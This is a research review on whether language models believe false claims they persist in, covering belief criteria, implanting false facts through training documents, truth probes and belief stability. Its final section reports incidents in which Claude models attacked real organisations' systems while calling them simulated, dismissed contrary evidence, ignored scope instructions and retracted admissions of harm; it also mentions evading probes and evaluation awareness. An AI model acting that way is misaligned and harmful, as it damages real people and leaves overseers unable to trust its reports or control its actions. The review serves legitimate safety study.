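Gemma stopped favouring its earlier answer when Kumaran and colleagues attributed that answer to a different model, and the models Tsui tested often overlooked errors in their own replies that they corrected in a user's message. The role-play account would explain both results, but a failure to check earlier claims would explain them equally well, because a model may examine other people's statements more carefully than its own.

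Giving the model a modest but careless character could help show whether it persists in a false claim because it is playing a role or because it fails to check the claim. If it is playing a role, it should back down when challenged, but if it fails to check, it should continue as before. The experiment would also need to include true claims, since a modest character might abandon those just as readily.

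**Hybrid and in-between states.** Egan's proposal needs evidence from many claims. If one persistent claim affected a model's calculations but not its use of tools, and another did the reverse, there would be little reason to attribute both to a single new kind of state. That result would be consistent with Schwitzgebel's view, since he expects the mixture of effects to vary.

No experiment could refute Schwitzgebel's view in general, because it is partly about what the word "believe" means, but an experiment could show that the view doesn't apply to a particular claim. If a model stated the claim however the question was worded, reasoned from it and relied on it when using tools, this would not be a case of in-between belief.

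The in-between view also implies that a correction may remove some of the tendencies that make up a claim and leave others. The model that admitted to inventing a person's experiences and then invented more is a possible example, although its later falsehoods were new ones. A clearer case would be a model that agrees the year is 2025 and then calculates everyone's age as though it were 2024. Whether that counts as persistence would depend on whether the experimenter measured the stated year or the calculated ages.

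## Experiments on whether models believe what they keep asserting

Researchers can test whether a model believes a claim by examining its internal states as well as its behaviour, but they first have to decide what would count as a belief inside a model. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like.

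### Conditions for a belief-like state

Accuracy requires the state to track the truth on questions the model should be able to answer, such as whether Paris is the capital of France. Coherence requires the model's states to be consistent with each other. If one marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, another should mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Uniformity requires the model to represent truth the same way in every subject, so that a method for reading it from sentences about cities also works on sentences about numbers. Use requires the model to rely on the state when it produces an answer. For example, if researchers push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella for a walk in the rain.

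Each of the four conditions can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and a false claim can meet all of them. The accuracy condition requires the state to be accurate in general, not on every claim. If a state marks true sentences as true in almost every case but also marks the false sentence "the year is 2024" as true, that error is what a mistaken belief would look like.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information, such as whether a sentence is true, from a model's activations. Early work showed that a probe's accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether it detects truth. One probe was more than 80% accurate on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences with "not" in them, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probe had probably learned to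 detect something that was only correlated with truth in the original sentences.

Herrmann and Levinstein favoured internal evidence partly because the models of 2024 did little but produce text. Many models now search the web and operate software, so their behaviour gives more evidence of what they believe. The four conditions describe a belief at a single moment, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how it should change when new information arrives during a conversation. Experiments on persistence have to test that separately.

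### Implanting false facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied false beliefs by implanting 24 false facts, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some were invented events from after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others contradicted recent news the model had seen, or were technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The most absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square, contradicted basic knowledge.

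The researchers implanted each fact in three ways. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (the instructions a model receives before the conversation) and kept the one that worked best. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit to change particular associations in the weights, for instance by linking cake baking with 450°F instead of 350°F. For document training, they generated 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other texts from a world in which the fact was true, and trained the model on these along with 40,000 ordinary web documents.

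The researchers tested whether a false fact affected more than direct answers by setting tasks that depended on it without mentioning it. For the cake temperature, a model might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at that heat. Prompted and document-trained models used the false facts in these tasks, except for the most absurd facts, while directly edited models mostly did not use them.

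A model trained on paraphrases of a single text repeated the false fact in direct answers about as often as one trained on varied documents, but used it much less in related reasoning.

### Why prompted claims collapsed

The researchers tested whether a model would hold onto false claims it had learned from training documents or been given in a prompt. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the false claim, or had Claude argue against the claim for four turns. The model held onto most of the claims it had learned from documents, apart from some of the absurd ones, but often abandoned those it had been given in a prompt.

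In August 2022, for example, 59% of Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. The researchers implanted the claim that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. When they told each model to answer according to what it actually believed, the document-trained model repeated the false result. The prompted model said the amendment had failed and gave its real name, "Value Them Both", although the implanted story called it "Value the Unborn".

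The real name could only have come from the model's original training, so the true result was still in the weights, and the model could recall it when told to ignore the prompt. Document training had changed the weights, and an instruction to ignore that training could not undo the change.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to combine the two methods by training models to treat facts in a marked part of the prompt as true. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the models still abandoned the claims when a user pushed back over several turns. Models held onto claims better when they had learned them directly from 10,000 documents.

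Longer reasoning did little to make models reject false claims they had learned from training documents. Slocum and colleagues implanted six such claims in Qwen3-32B and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. In at most 10% of cases, it switched between the false claim and the truth while reasoning. These switches were usually towards the truth when the claim was absurd and away from it when the claim was plausible. Lee found that longer reasoning helped a model correct its answers to exam questions, but the model could often work those answers out. A model can't work out the result of a vote in Kansas and can only try to recall it from weights that training has altered.

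### Arguments and evidence

A false claim that survives a debate has not necessarily persisted against evidence, because the debates could contain very little of it. In one published exchange about Kansas, Claude argued that a four-point margin was too narrow for the law to change immediately. This objection was weak, and Claude did not mention the actual result.

Slocum and colleagues also gave the document-trained models much stronger evidence, in the form of results from a made-up web search that set out the true facts in detail. The models then asserted the false facts much less often. So they kept the implanted claims when given weak arguments but often dropped them when an apparently good source contradicted them in detail, which is roughly how we would want beliefs to respond to evidence.

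However, when its search results supported a false claim, the original model moved towards it about as far as the trained models had moved towards the truth, for most kinds of fact. The models seem to have followed the search results whether or not the results were correct.

The researchers also varied where the same account appeared. It had the least effect in the system prompt, more in a user's message and the most as a search result. So the source can matter even when the content stays the same, which may help explain why Gemini 3 accepted the year only once it could search. However, placement wasn't the only difference, because the search test also included a partial reply in which the model had chosen to search.

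### The role of plausibility

The less plausible a false fact was to the original model, the harder it was to implant. Slocum and colleagues measured plausibility as the probability the model gave to the false answers in multiple-choice questions before any training. This measure accounted for about 60% of the differences between facts on most tests. The model's own ratings of each fact's plausibility were a much weaker predictor.

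This is good evidence that trained expectations affect how easily a model adopts a new claim. The documents' apparent credibility had little effect. Replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones made no clear difference, and neither did removing them. A source's authority may therefore affect how models respond to a prompt, as Shih and colleagues found, but not what they learn from documents in training.

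With absurd facts, the results depended on how the researchers questioned the model. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This case fits well with Schwitzgebel's view that some states fall between believing and not believing.

The main tests probably understate how common in-between states are. Another model judged whether each response fitted the true fact or the false one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous responses. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it also removes some of the evidence for such states.

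### Believing and pretending

A model could pass many of these tests by playing a character who believes the false fact. To check this, Slocum and colleagues told a model that had not been trained on the fact to pretend it was true. The model did well on ordinary questions, but its performance fell sharply when they asked it to scrutinise its own reasoning. When a false answer would cause real harm, the pretending model also dropped technical falsehoods and false claims about recent events much more often than the document-trained model did.

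The researchers then put a warning at the top of every training document saying that its contents were false. This made little difference, except with absurd claims. But when they trained a model on conversations in which it was instructed to pretend a claim was true, it didn't assert the claim after they removed the instructions. Training a model to pretend a claim is true therefore has a different effect from training it on documents that assert the claim.

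This doesn't rule out every kind of role play. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that it is just as hard to establish what a specially trained model believes as it is for an ordinary model. Document training might have changed the character the model plays in every conversation. But if that character reasons from the claim, defends it and keeps it even when it could cause harm, calling the claim part of a role makes little practical difference.

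### Internal resemblance to true beliefs

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to the implanted facts. Except for the most absurd facts, the probes tended to classify the false version as true and the true version as false. This happened whether the facts were implanted by prompting or by training on documents, even though models often abandoned the prompted claims under scrutiny. So when a standard probe classifies a claim as true, that is poor evidence that the model will hold onto it.

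In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any consistent internal difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and added 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested them on the remaining one. When the facts had been implanted by training the model on documents, the probes recognised most of the false ones. But they missed all the invented events dated after the model's training data ended, and three of the five dated earlier.

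Slocum and colleagues take a probe's success as a sign that the model may "know" a fact is false even if its behaviour doesn't show it. There is a less interesting explanation, though. The generated documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, and some of the internal features the probe relied on responded to how normal or conventional something was. The probe might therefore have detected that a fact was surprising, not that the model disbelieved it. (Asking a trained model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted fact.)

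### How far the results extend

Other experiments suggest that document training can produce much shallower changes. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that models trained on generated documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses expressed different attitudes when asked directly, but behaved no differently in related tasks. One reason may be that an attitude to factory farming rarely determines how to do a task, whereas code for an oven has to set a temperature.

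*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used many of the same tests on an implanted belief about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. Training a model to reward hack can make it misbehave in other ways too, and the implanted belief did not prevent this. A claim can therefore affect a model's answers without affecting what it later learns, though we might expect a belief to affect both.

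The amount of training needed also varies. Slocum and colleagues usually needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, but *Layer of Truth* reports that very little false text during further training was enough to reverse some factual claims.

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* draws a more sceptical conclusion from a replication of earlier work on document training. It attributes most of the problem to the measurements and describes models as having a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than clear-cut beliefs that a test could easily check. This would explain why whether a model seems to believe something depends so much on which tendencies researchers measure.

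### Graded belief stability

Two claims may look equally strong on their own and still differ in how well they fit with a model's other claims. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, define the stability of a believed claim $P$ as

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of statements } x},$$

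where $x$ stands for each other statement on the topic that the model does not reject, and $t$ is the threshold for belief.

Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and a model gives a probability of 0.9 to both "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway". There are four other statements it doesn't reject, including "Oslo is in Sweden". The Paris claim stays above 0.6 whichever of the four the model takes as given, so its stability is 4/4, or 1. The claim that Oslo is in Norway stays at about 0.9 with three of them but falls to 0.2 given "Oslo is in Sweden", so its stability is 3/4, or 0.75.

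Dies and colleagues used probes to estimate these probabilities in 12 open models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each pair of statements, they gave the model a sentence of the form "Given $x$, $P$" and read from its activations how far it treated the sentence as true. The statements were about where cities are, what medicines are used for and what words mean. For a typical model, average stability was 0.88 on cities, 0.71 on medicines and 0.74 on words. A claim's own probability typically explained less than half of the variation in its stability.

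They then paired claims that had similar probabilities but different stability, and challenged the model's answer to each one three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and topic (83.3%), the probability of the model's first answer moved more, on average, for the less stable claims. So stability seems to help predict how much a challenge will shift that probability, even among claims the model is similarly confident about.

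The effect was small, however. The median difference was between one and three percentage points per challenge, depending on the topic, and only 11 of the 36 results were clearly above zero. The measure of movement counted increases in confidence as well as decreases. The challenges simulated a user who simply disagreed, as did some of those that Sokol and colleagues used, so the experiment is more relevant to giving way than to persistence despite evidence.

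It is also unclear how much of the stability score reflects real connections between beliefs. Most pairs of statements about cities concern different cities, and learning where one city is should rarely affect what a model believes about another. Yet an average stability of 0.88 means about one statement in eight pushed a claim below the threshold. Many of these drops probably came from the model's sensitivity to irrelevant text.

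A false claim that resisted all evidence would be very stable, so Dies and colleagues don't treat stability as good in itself. The measure would be most useful here if researchers applied it to claims a model had got wrong, then showed the model evidence against them. If beliefs support one another, the most stable false claims should be the hardest to correct.

### Statements and actions that change separately

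If a model believes a claim, changing its mind about that claim should usually change what it does as well as what it says. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions on moral, safety and political questions, and also gave them tasks in which their choice of tool implied a position. For example, a model might say whether it supports veganism and also choose a restaurant. The models then debated another model, read its attempts to persuade them, read long texts or did research. Afterwards, they answered the same questions and did the same tasks again.

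| | Stated positions that changed | Actions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, after a debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4, after reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, after reading | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5, after its own research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

GPT-5 changed its statements more than its actions after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 did the reverse. If the figures for statements and actions cover the same questions, at least 15% of Claude's actions changed on questions where its stated position did not. When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, their stated positions changed mostly early in the conversation, while their actions kept changing as it went on.

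Geng and colleagues conclude in their summary that the two kinds of change align, but their detailed results support only a partial match. The tasks may explain part of the gap, because a choice of tool is an imperfect sign of a moral or political view. For example, a person who supports veganism can still pick a steakhouse for a friend's birthday.

These questions also have no agreed answers, so the results can't show a model correcting an error or persisting in one. Even so, they are a reason not to judge a correction only by what the model says next. A model might concede a fact but keep acting on the old claim. It might also keep repeating the old claim after it has started to act on the correction, which would look like double bookkeeping.

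### Truth probes and hidden knowledge

A model might also represent the truth internally while asserting a falsehood. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reviews several studies in which probes recovered the right answer from a model that was giving a wrong one. In one, researchers trained models to make mistakes in certain contexts and could still read the correct answers from the models' activations.

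One method borrows from the concealed information test used in criminal investigations. An examiner shows a suspect several objects, only one of which was at the crime scene, and looks for a distinctive bodily response to that object. The version for language models compares a model's internal response to the correct option with its responses to the wrong ones. This comparison is meant to show which answer the model recognises, regardless of which one it gives.

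Such results show that a model can have the correct information while holding onto a false claim, but not that it always does. Tran applied a truth probe to Qwen2.5-7B during conversations in which the model kept or changed its answers, and the probe's reading tracked whichever answer the model kept. If the model had continued to represent the truth while defending a wrong answer, we might have expected the reading to diverge from the answer. But the probe may have been detecting the model's commitment to its answer rather than whether the model took the answer to be true.

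Tran also describes earlier findings that should make us cautious about probes. One is that signals of truthfulness are concentrated in the words of the answer itself and transfer poorly from one set of questions to another. Another is that when two models talk, an assertion by one can shift the other's internal representation of whether a claim is true. A probe reading taken after a long argument may therefore differ from one taken at the start.

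An accurate probe shows only that a model's activations contain information about the truth, and the model may not be using that information. For example, after a model has spelled out the word "seventeen", its activations contain information about each letter. A sufficiently powerful probe could learn to count the e's itself and report "four", even if the model never represented the total.

A simple probe is less likely to work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the model's internal state. Testing the probe on subjects that were not in its training data also helps. But to show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the answer changes. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment in which researchers altered the states that seemed to mark a statement as true or false and measured the effect on the model's judgment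 of the statement. That is good evidence about how the model judges statements, but the model may not use the same state when it defends an earlier answer.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* cites work in which researchers altered a model's activations to evade a probe. The probe detected none of the model's harmful behaviour, although it continued. The behaviour evidently didn't depend on the signal the probe was reading.

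Researchers can also look for hidden knowledge without a probe. *Telling FIBS* (2026) counts a model as believing a statement it denies if some pressure in the context causes the denial and the model would very probably state the truth without that pressure. It also counts the model as believing the statement if the model went through training in which it could do well only by learning that the statement was true.

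If a model's earlier answer counts as pressure, the first test fits many of the errors in the snowballing experiment, because GPT-4 recognised them as errors when asked about them separately. The test fits the "seventeen" exchange much less well. GPT-Live-1 had given a different wrong answer in July, so there is no sign that it would have said "four" if nobody had argued with it.

### What the results favour

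The best evidence that a persistent false claim can be a belief comes from experiments in which models learned plausible facts from documents. The models drew conclusions from these facts in tasks that never mentioned them, which is hard to explain on the empty-speech account. The models also held onto the facts in situations where a model that was only pretending gave them up. The doxastic view is therefore a reasonable starting point for errors learned in ordinary training, such as an outdated year. However, someone who thinks belief requires a mind or consciousness could accept all these results and still reject that view.

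Prompted claims fit a non-doxastic view better. The models relied on them while working but often dropped them when told to say what they really believed. This is close to what Frankish calls acceptance. But telling a model to answer from its own knowledge would not always be a fair test of acceptance, because a shop's chatbot, for example, may never have learned the shop's new returns policy during training.

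The false law of gravity is the clearest evidence of a state between belief and disbelief, because the same model used the law in one setting and rejected it in another. The differences between models' stated positions and their actions are weaker evidence, because they may partly reflect how Geng and colleagues measured them.

A model may keep asserting a claim under argument, be graded as highly stable, and have a probe of its internal states classify the claim as true. A firmly held belief should produce all three results, but so could a strong habit of producing certain text, together with the internal states that support it. The results are more informative when the model also reasons and acts in ways that fit the claim.

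None of these experiments implanted a false claim by putting it in the model's own earlier reply, so they provide little evidence on whether GPT-Live-1 believed that "seventeen" has three e's. Researchers could insert a miscount into a model's reply and then give it a task that depends on the number, such as working out which letter tiles to buy for a sign that spells the word. If the model ordered three e's, the miscount would have affected more than its defence of its answer. If it ordered four and still insisted there were three, that would be a clear case of double bookkeeping.

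## The Claude models that took the real internet for a simulation

A far more harmful case of models holding onto a false claim came to light in the summer of 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had told several of them that they were in a simulated cybersecurity exercise with no internet access. Because of a configuration error they did have access, and they broke into real organisations' systems while trying to complete the exercise. Two of them, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model, kept describing what they found as a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports many experiments on how these two models treated evidence that they were not in a simulation.

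Two other models made a different mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed the company was taking part in the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also treated its targets as part of the exercise, but never called its surroundings simulated.

### From false belief to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had attributed the incidents mainly to a false belief. Anthropic had told the models they were offline, so they had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic judged this closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which the models themselves behave in ways their developers didn't intend.

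In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now faulted the models for biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify what they were doing) and recklessness (being willing to continue a task even when that could cause harm).

Mythos 5 had considered early on that it might be on the real internet, and wrote that its plan would then be a real attack and "NOT okay". According to Anthropic's July account, it rejected the possibility because it didn't recognise the organisations vouching for the security of its connections, although they were genuine, and because it took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged them. Gemini 3 had also treated a correct date as a sign of fakery the previous year. When real security scanners later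 responded to Mythos 5's actions, it called them scripted actors.

Most of what we know about these incidents comes from Anthropic, which made the models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate them, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. It does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is separate from that investigation and based only on a document from Anthropic. The best outside check so far is a British government study of Mythos 5 in a similar incident.

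### The same evidence, alone and in context

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from its run, such as the text of a web page, one at a time and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run itself, Anthropic found only three cases, about 1%, in which the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real. The model treated the evidence as simulated in 72% of cases and ignored the question in 27%.

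These figures aren't quite comparable, because the copies were answering a direct question and the original model was making remarks unprompted. But the difference remains if we count only the cases in which the original model took a position. In about 99% of those, it favoured the view that it was in a simulation.

The weights were the same in both conditions, so a fixed inability to recognise real systems can't explain the result. However, the copies lacked the original model's earlier reasoning and the instructions that said it was offline. Either could have distorted the original's reading of the evidence. To separate their effects, researchers would need to give fresh copies the original instructions along with the evidence.

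Another experiment helps tell them apart. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, around action 70, Mythos 5 acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. The rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero around action 1,400, when the model carried out the plan.

The instructions stayed the same during that time, while the evidence that the internet was real grew. If the instructions alone had made the model keep claiming otherwise, it should have been most insistent when it had seen the least evidence. Instead, it grew more insistent, which suggests that something in the accumulating context was responsible. The obvious candidate is the model's own descriptions of a simulation.

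The software twice replaced the long history with a summary to save space, a step known as compaction. Acknowledgement fell from between 5% and 25% to almost nothing after the first compaction, then jumped to about 40% after the second and settled near 30%. The second summary may have dropped some of the text that supported the claim, which would explain the jump, but the earlier fall shows that shortening the history isn't enough by itself to raise acknowledgement.

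Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 continued mainly because it had already started, by replaying the run from points near harmful actions and adding a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model never stopped without the message, and it stopped 90% of the time when the message was the last thing in the context. It stopped 55% of the time when one turn of its own activity followed the message, 45% with two turns and 40% with three.

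The message was about permission, so it gave the model no evidence that the systems were real. But it does show how quickly the model's own activity could outweigh a clear instruction. It also makes the original instructions a less likely explanation for the false claim. If a message could lose more than half its effect in three turns, a sentence from hundreds of turns earlier probably needed the model's own restatements to keep it alive. (That inference would be weaker if the model gave its opening instructions special weight.)

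### Talk of reality without a change of course

In another set of replays, Anthropic edited the evidence in the transcript and let Mythos 5 continue for five turns. When the researchers added signs that the systems were real just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it said they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, much the same as without those signs. At an earlier point, when it was only exploring, it took such actions in 74% to 89% of replays, whatever evidence the researchers added. In one replay, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real thing or a very complete simulation, "proceeding regardless".

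The claim about a simulation may still have influenced what the model did, although this looks like strong evidence that it didn't. A belief affects action only in combination with an agent's goals and the risks it is willing to take. Suppose an agent will carry on unless it is at least 95% sure that a system is real. Evidence that raises its confidence from 5% to 60% will greatly change what it says but not what it does. That agent has a belief about the system and is also reckless.

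Mythos 5's response to stronger evidence fits this explanation. The researchers added one line to a tool's output to tell the model that the system was live on the public internet and not a replica. The model then abandoned its original route in every replay, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So its plan depended on its belief that the systems might be simulated.

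The model also rarely acknowledged that its actions might affect real people or systems, even with added signs that the internet was real. When the researchers asked about this at the end of these replays, it acknowledged the possibility 10% of the time with the original evidence, 17% with the signs of reality, and 3% with added signs of a simulation. The difference between 10% and 17% could be due to chance.

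The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found a similar gap between a model's words and actions in an incident during one of its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. The model's mistake was to call real strangers "personas" and treat them as part of the exercise. A configuration error that misinformed the model about the network therefore can't explain every such incident.

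Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, replayed the institute's incident with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its work so far, adding more and more information that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When asked about the situation after about four edits, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. When allowed to continue its work, it kept attacking in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

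Six of the seven models the researchers tested often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the person was real, just three models, all of them Claude models, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

The models' answers and attacks came from separate continuations of the same transcript. A question makes a model consider something that it might otherwise never raise. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the models' reasoning mentioned possible harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. Part of the gap between answers and attacks may therefore come from models not asking themselves the question, rather than from double bookkeeping, in which a model answers it one way and acts another.

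Mythos 5 also often gave poor reasons. It noticed that the person's project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and inferred that the person was an AI. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file is weak evidence, and it would be no evidence at all if a human and a planted character were equally likely to have one. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that the setting was a simulation. Ordinary carelessness should sometimes produce bad arguments for the opposite conclusion, so this pattern is good evidence of bias.

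### Answers that changed without new evidence

Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when a question came as a private note that its operators would not read, up from 13% otherwise. Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people. But the invitation to write privately may itself make an admission more likely, whatever the model takes to be true. The evidence about the internet was the same with and without the private note, so at least some of the answers depended on something other than that evidence. Even in private, most answers contained no such admission, which is a reason not to treat the notes as revealing what the model "really" thought.

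The model also acknowledged possible harm slightly less often after dangerous actions (13% of the time) than after other actions (17%). Anthropic considers both effects small.

Follow-up questions had a larger effect. When Mythos 5 conceded some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases, it backed away from the concession and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2%.

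To justify a fall from 5% to 1.5%, a Bayesian would need evidence about three and a half times as likely in a simulation as on the real internet:

$$\frac{0.05/0.95}{0.015/0.985} \approx 3.5.$$

The question contained no evidence of that kind and only made the original answer awkward, because the model had already said it would not take this step against a real target. Anthropic concludes that the model's contradictory answers cannot all be honest reports of its beliefs. Alternatively, the model may have had no settled estimate and produced each number to suit the conversation.

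Activation readings offer weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express. One tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word. It found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control text.

The other tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a paragraph of description. The model explicitly mentioned a simulation for 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the description suggested that something was real, even though the nearby text did not. For example, when the model checked a payment page it called simulated, the description referred to a real one.

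The autoencoder can produce unfounded output, and single words are hard to interpret, so Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive on their own. The readings are compatible with hidden knowledge but don't establish it, because, as with truth probes, they may also reflect information from the context that the model wasn't using.

The same applies to signs of rationalisation, which the autoencoder found consistently in 103 of 2,430 answers that called the model's actions harmless. A description such as "building a justification for continuing" may just be an accurate summary of the text, because the model was writing an argument for carrying on.

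### The model that tested its surroundings

The unreleased research model put much more effort into checking whether the internet it had reached was real. After its intended target shut down, it spent about 50,000 tokens running tests. Some results were ambiguous. A security certificate matched the genuine one exactly, but one reply seemed to come back too quickly to have crossed a real network. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet.

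Separate copies of this model judged that 66% of the test results pointed to a real system. The original had classed 31% as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous, and took no position on the rest. The gap is smaller than Mythos 5's, partly because the comparison covers only the period when the model was examining whether the system was real. The model's conclusion was not a fluke, since it concluded that the system was simulated in 75% of Anthropic's replays of this period.

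The researchers later told the model that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of reality, and asked whether that was biased. It agreed at least partly in every answer and fully in 60% of them. In 28%, it also decided that the environment was real after all. These concessions are encouraging, but the question was leading and models readily agree with users who criticise them, so the model may sometimes have agreed only because it was criticised. Still, Mythos 5 admitted bias only about 23% of the time at a key point in its own transcript, so a leading question doesn't always produce an admission.

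The research model eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped. The July account presented this as a hopeful sign that more advanced models might respond better. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

A statement placed in the model's own reasoning did reliably affect its behaviour. When the researchers began the reasoning with an assertion that the environment was real, the model stopped in every replay. When the assertion was that the environment was simulated, it never stopped, and with a neutral opening it stopped 14% of the time. In this model, then, a claim about reality affected actions as we would expect a belief to, but evidence had too little effect on the claim.

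The model's drive to finish its task seems to have contributed. When it could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed, it gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its target. When the researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked, but it always looked for other targets that might be simulated.

### The search for a cause in training

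Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. Milder forms, in which a model noticed a rule and argued its way around it, appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of the training episodes Anthropic examined across five models. The rates did not rise during training, so the rewards don't seem to have directly reinforced the habit.

In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that the environment was simulated. These episodes mostly involved mock websites, so the model was usually right about the simulation. Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulations may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. Such a trained expectation might outweigh evidence. But the fresh copies had the same training and still judged most of the evidence to be real, so the tendency would have to depend on the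 model being in the middle of a task.

The evidence about what reduces the problem is better. Anthropic had developed impossible training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. It didn't use them in the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, but now considers leaving them out a mistake. Researchers took a version from midway through training and trained it on a wider set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, this version averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

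Later models did better still, with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 averaging 1.7 and 1.6 on a similar test. In simulated versions of the incidents, they took a severely harmful action in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Both later models did so only after saying that the environment was fake. They were right in these tests, so it is hard to know how they would behave if they wrongly believed a real environment was fake.

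The improvement might also come partly from models recognising when developers are testing them. Anthropic audits its models for conversations in which a model's internal state suggests that it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the share as 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that a later model, Opus 5.5, attacked less often partly because it was aware of being tested.

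### How each view copes with the case

No single account of persistence fits both models, and each has at least one result that is hard to explain.

| View | The finding that most embarrasses it |
|---|---|
| The prompt set a strong, protected prior | Under the same instructions, Mythos 5 became less willing to acknowledge real effects as the evidence for them grew |
| The model failed to check an earlier claim | The research model checked at length and usually reached the wrong conclusion |
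| The claim was an irrational belief | Mythos 5's answers changed with privacy and awkward questions, although the evidence did not |
| The claim did not steer action | One unambiguous line stopped Mythos 5's original plan |

The idea of a protected prior explains how realistic detail could count for so little. If Mythos 5 assumed that a simulation might copy the internet perfectly, more detail could not overturn its claim, just as more evidence from a source it suspected of fabrication could not. This would also explain why the line denying that the system was a replica worked so well, since it challenged that assumption directly. But a perfect simulation could have printed that line too, so a model fully committed to the assumption should have dismissed it.

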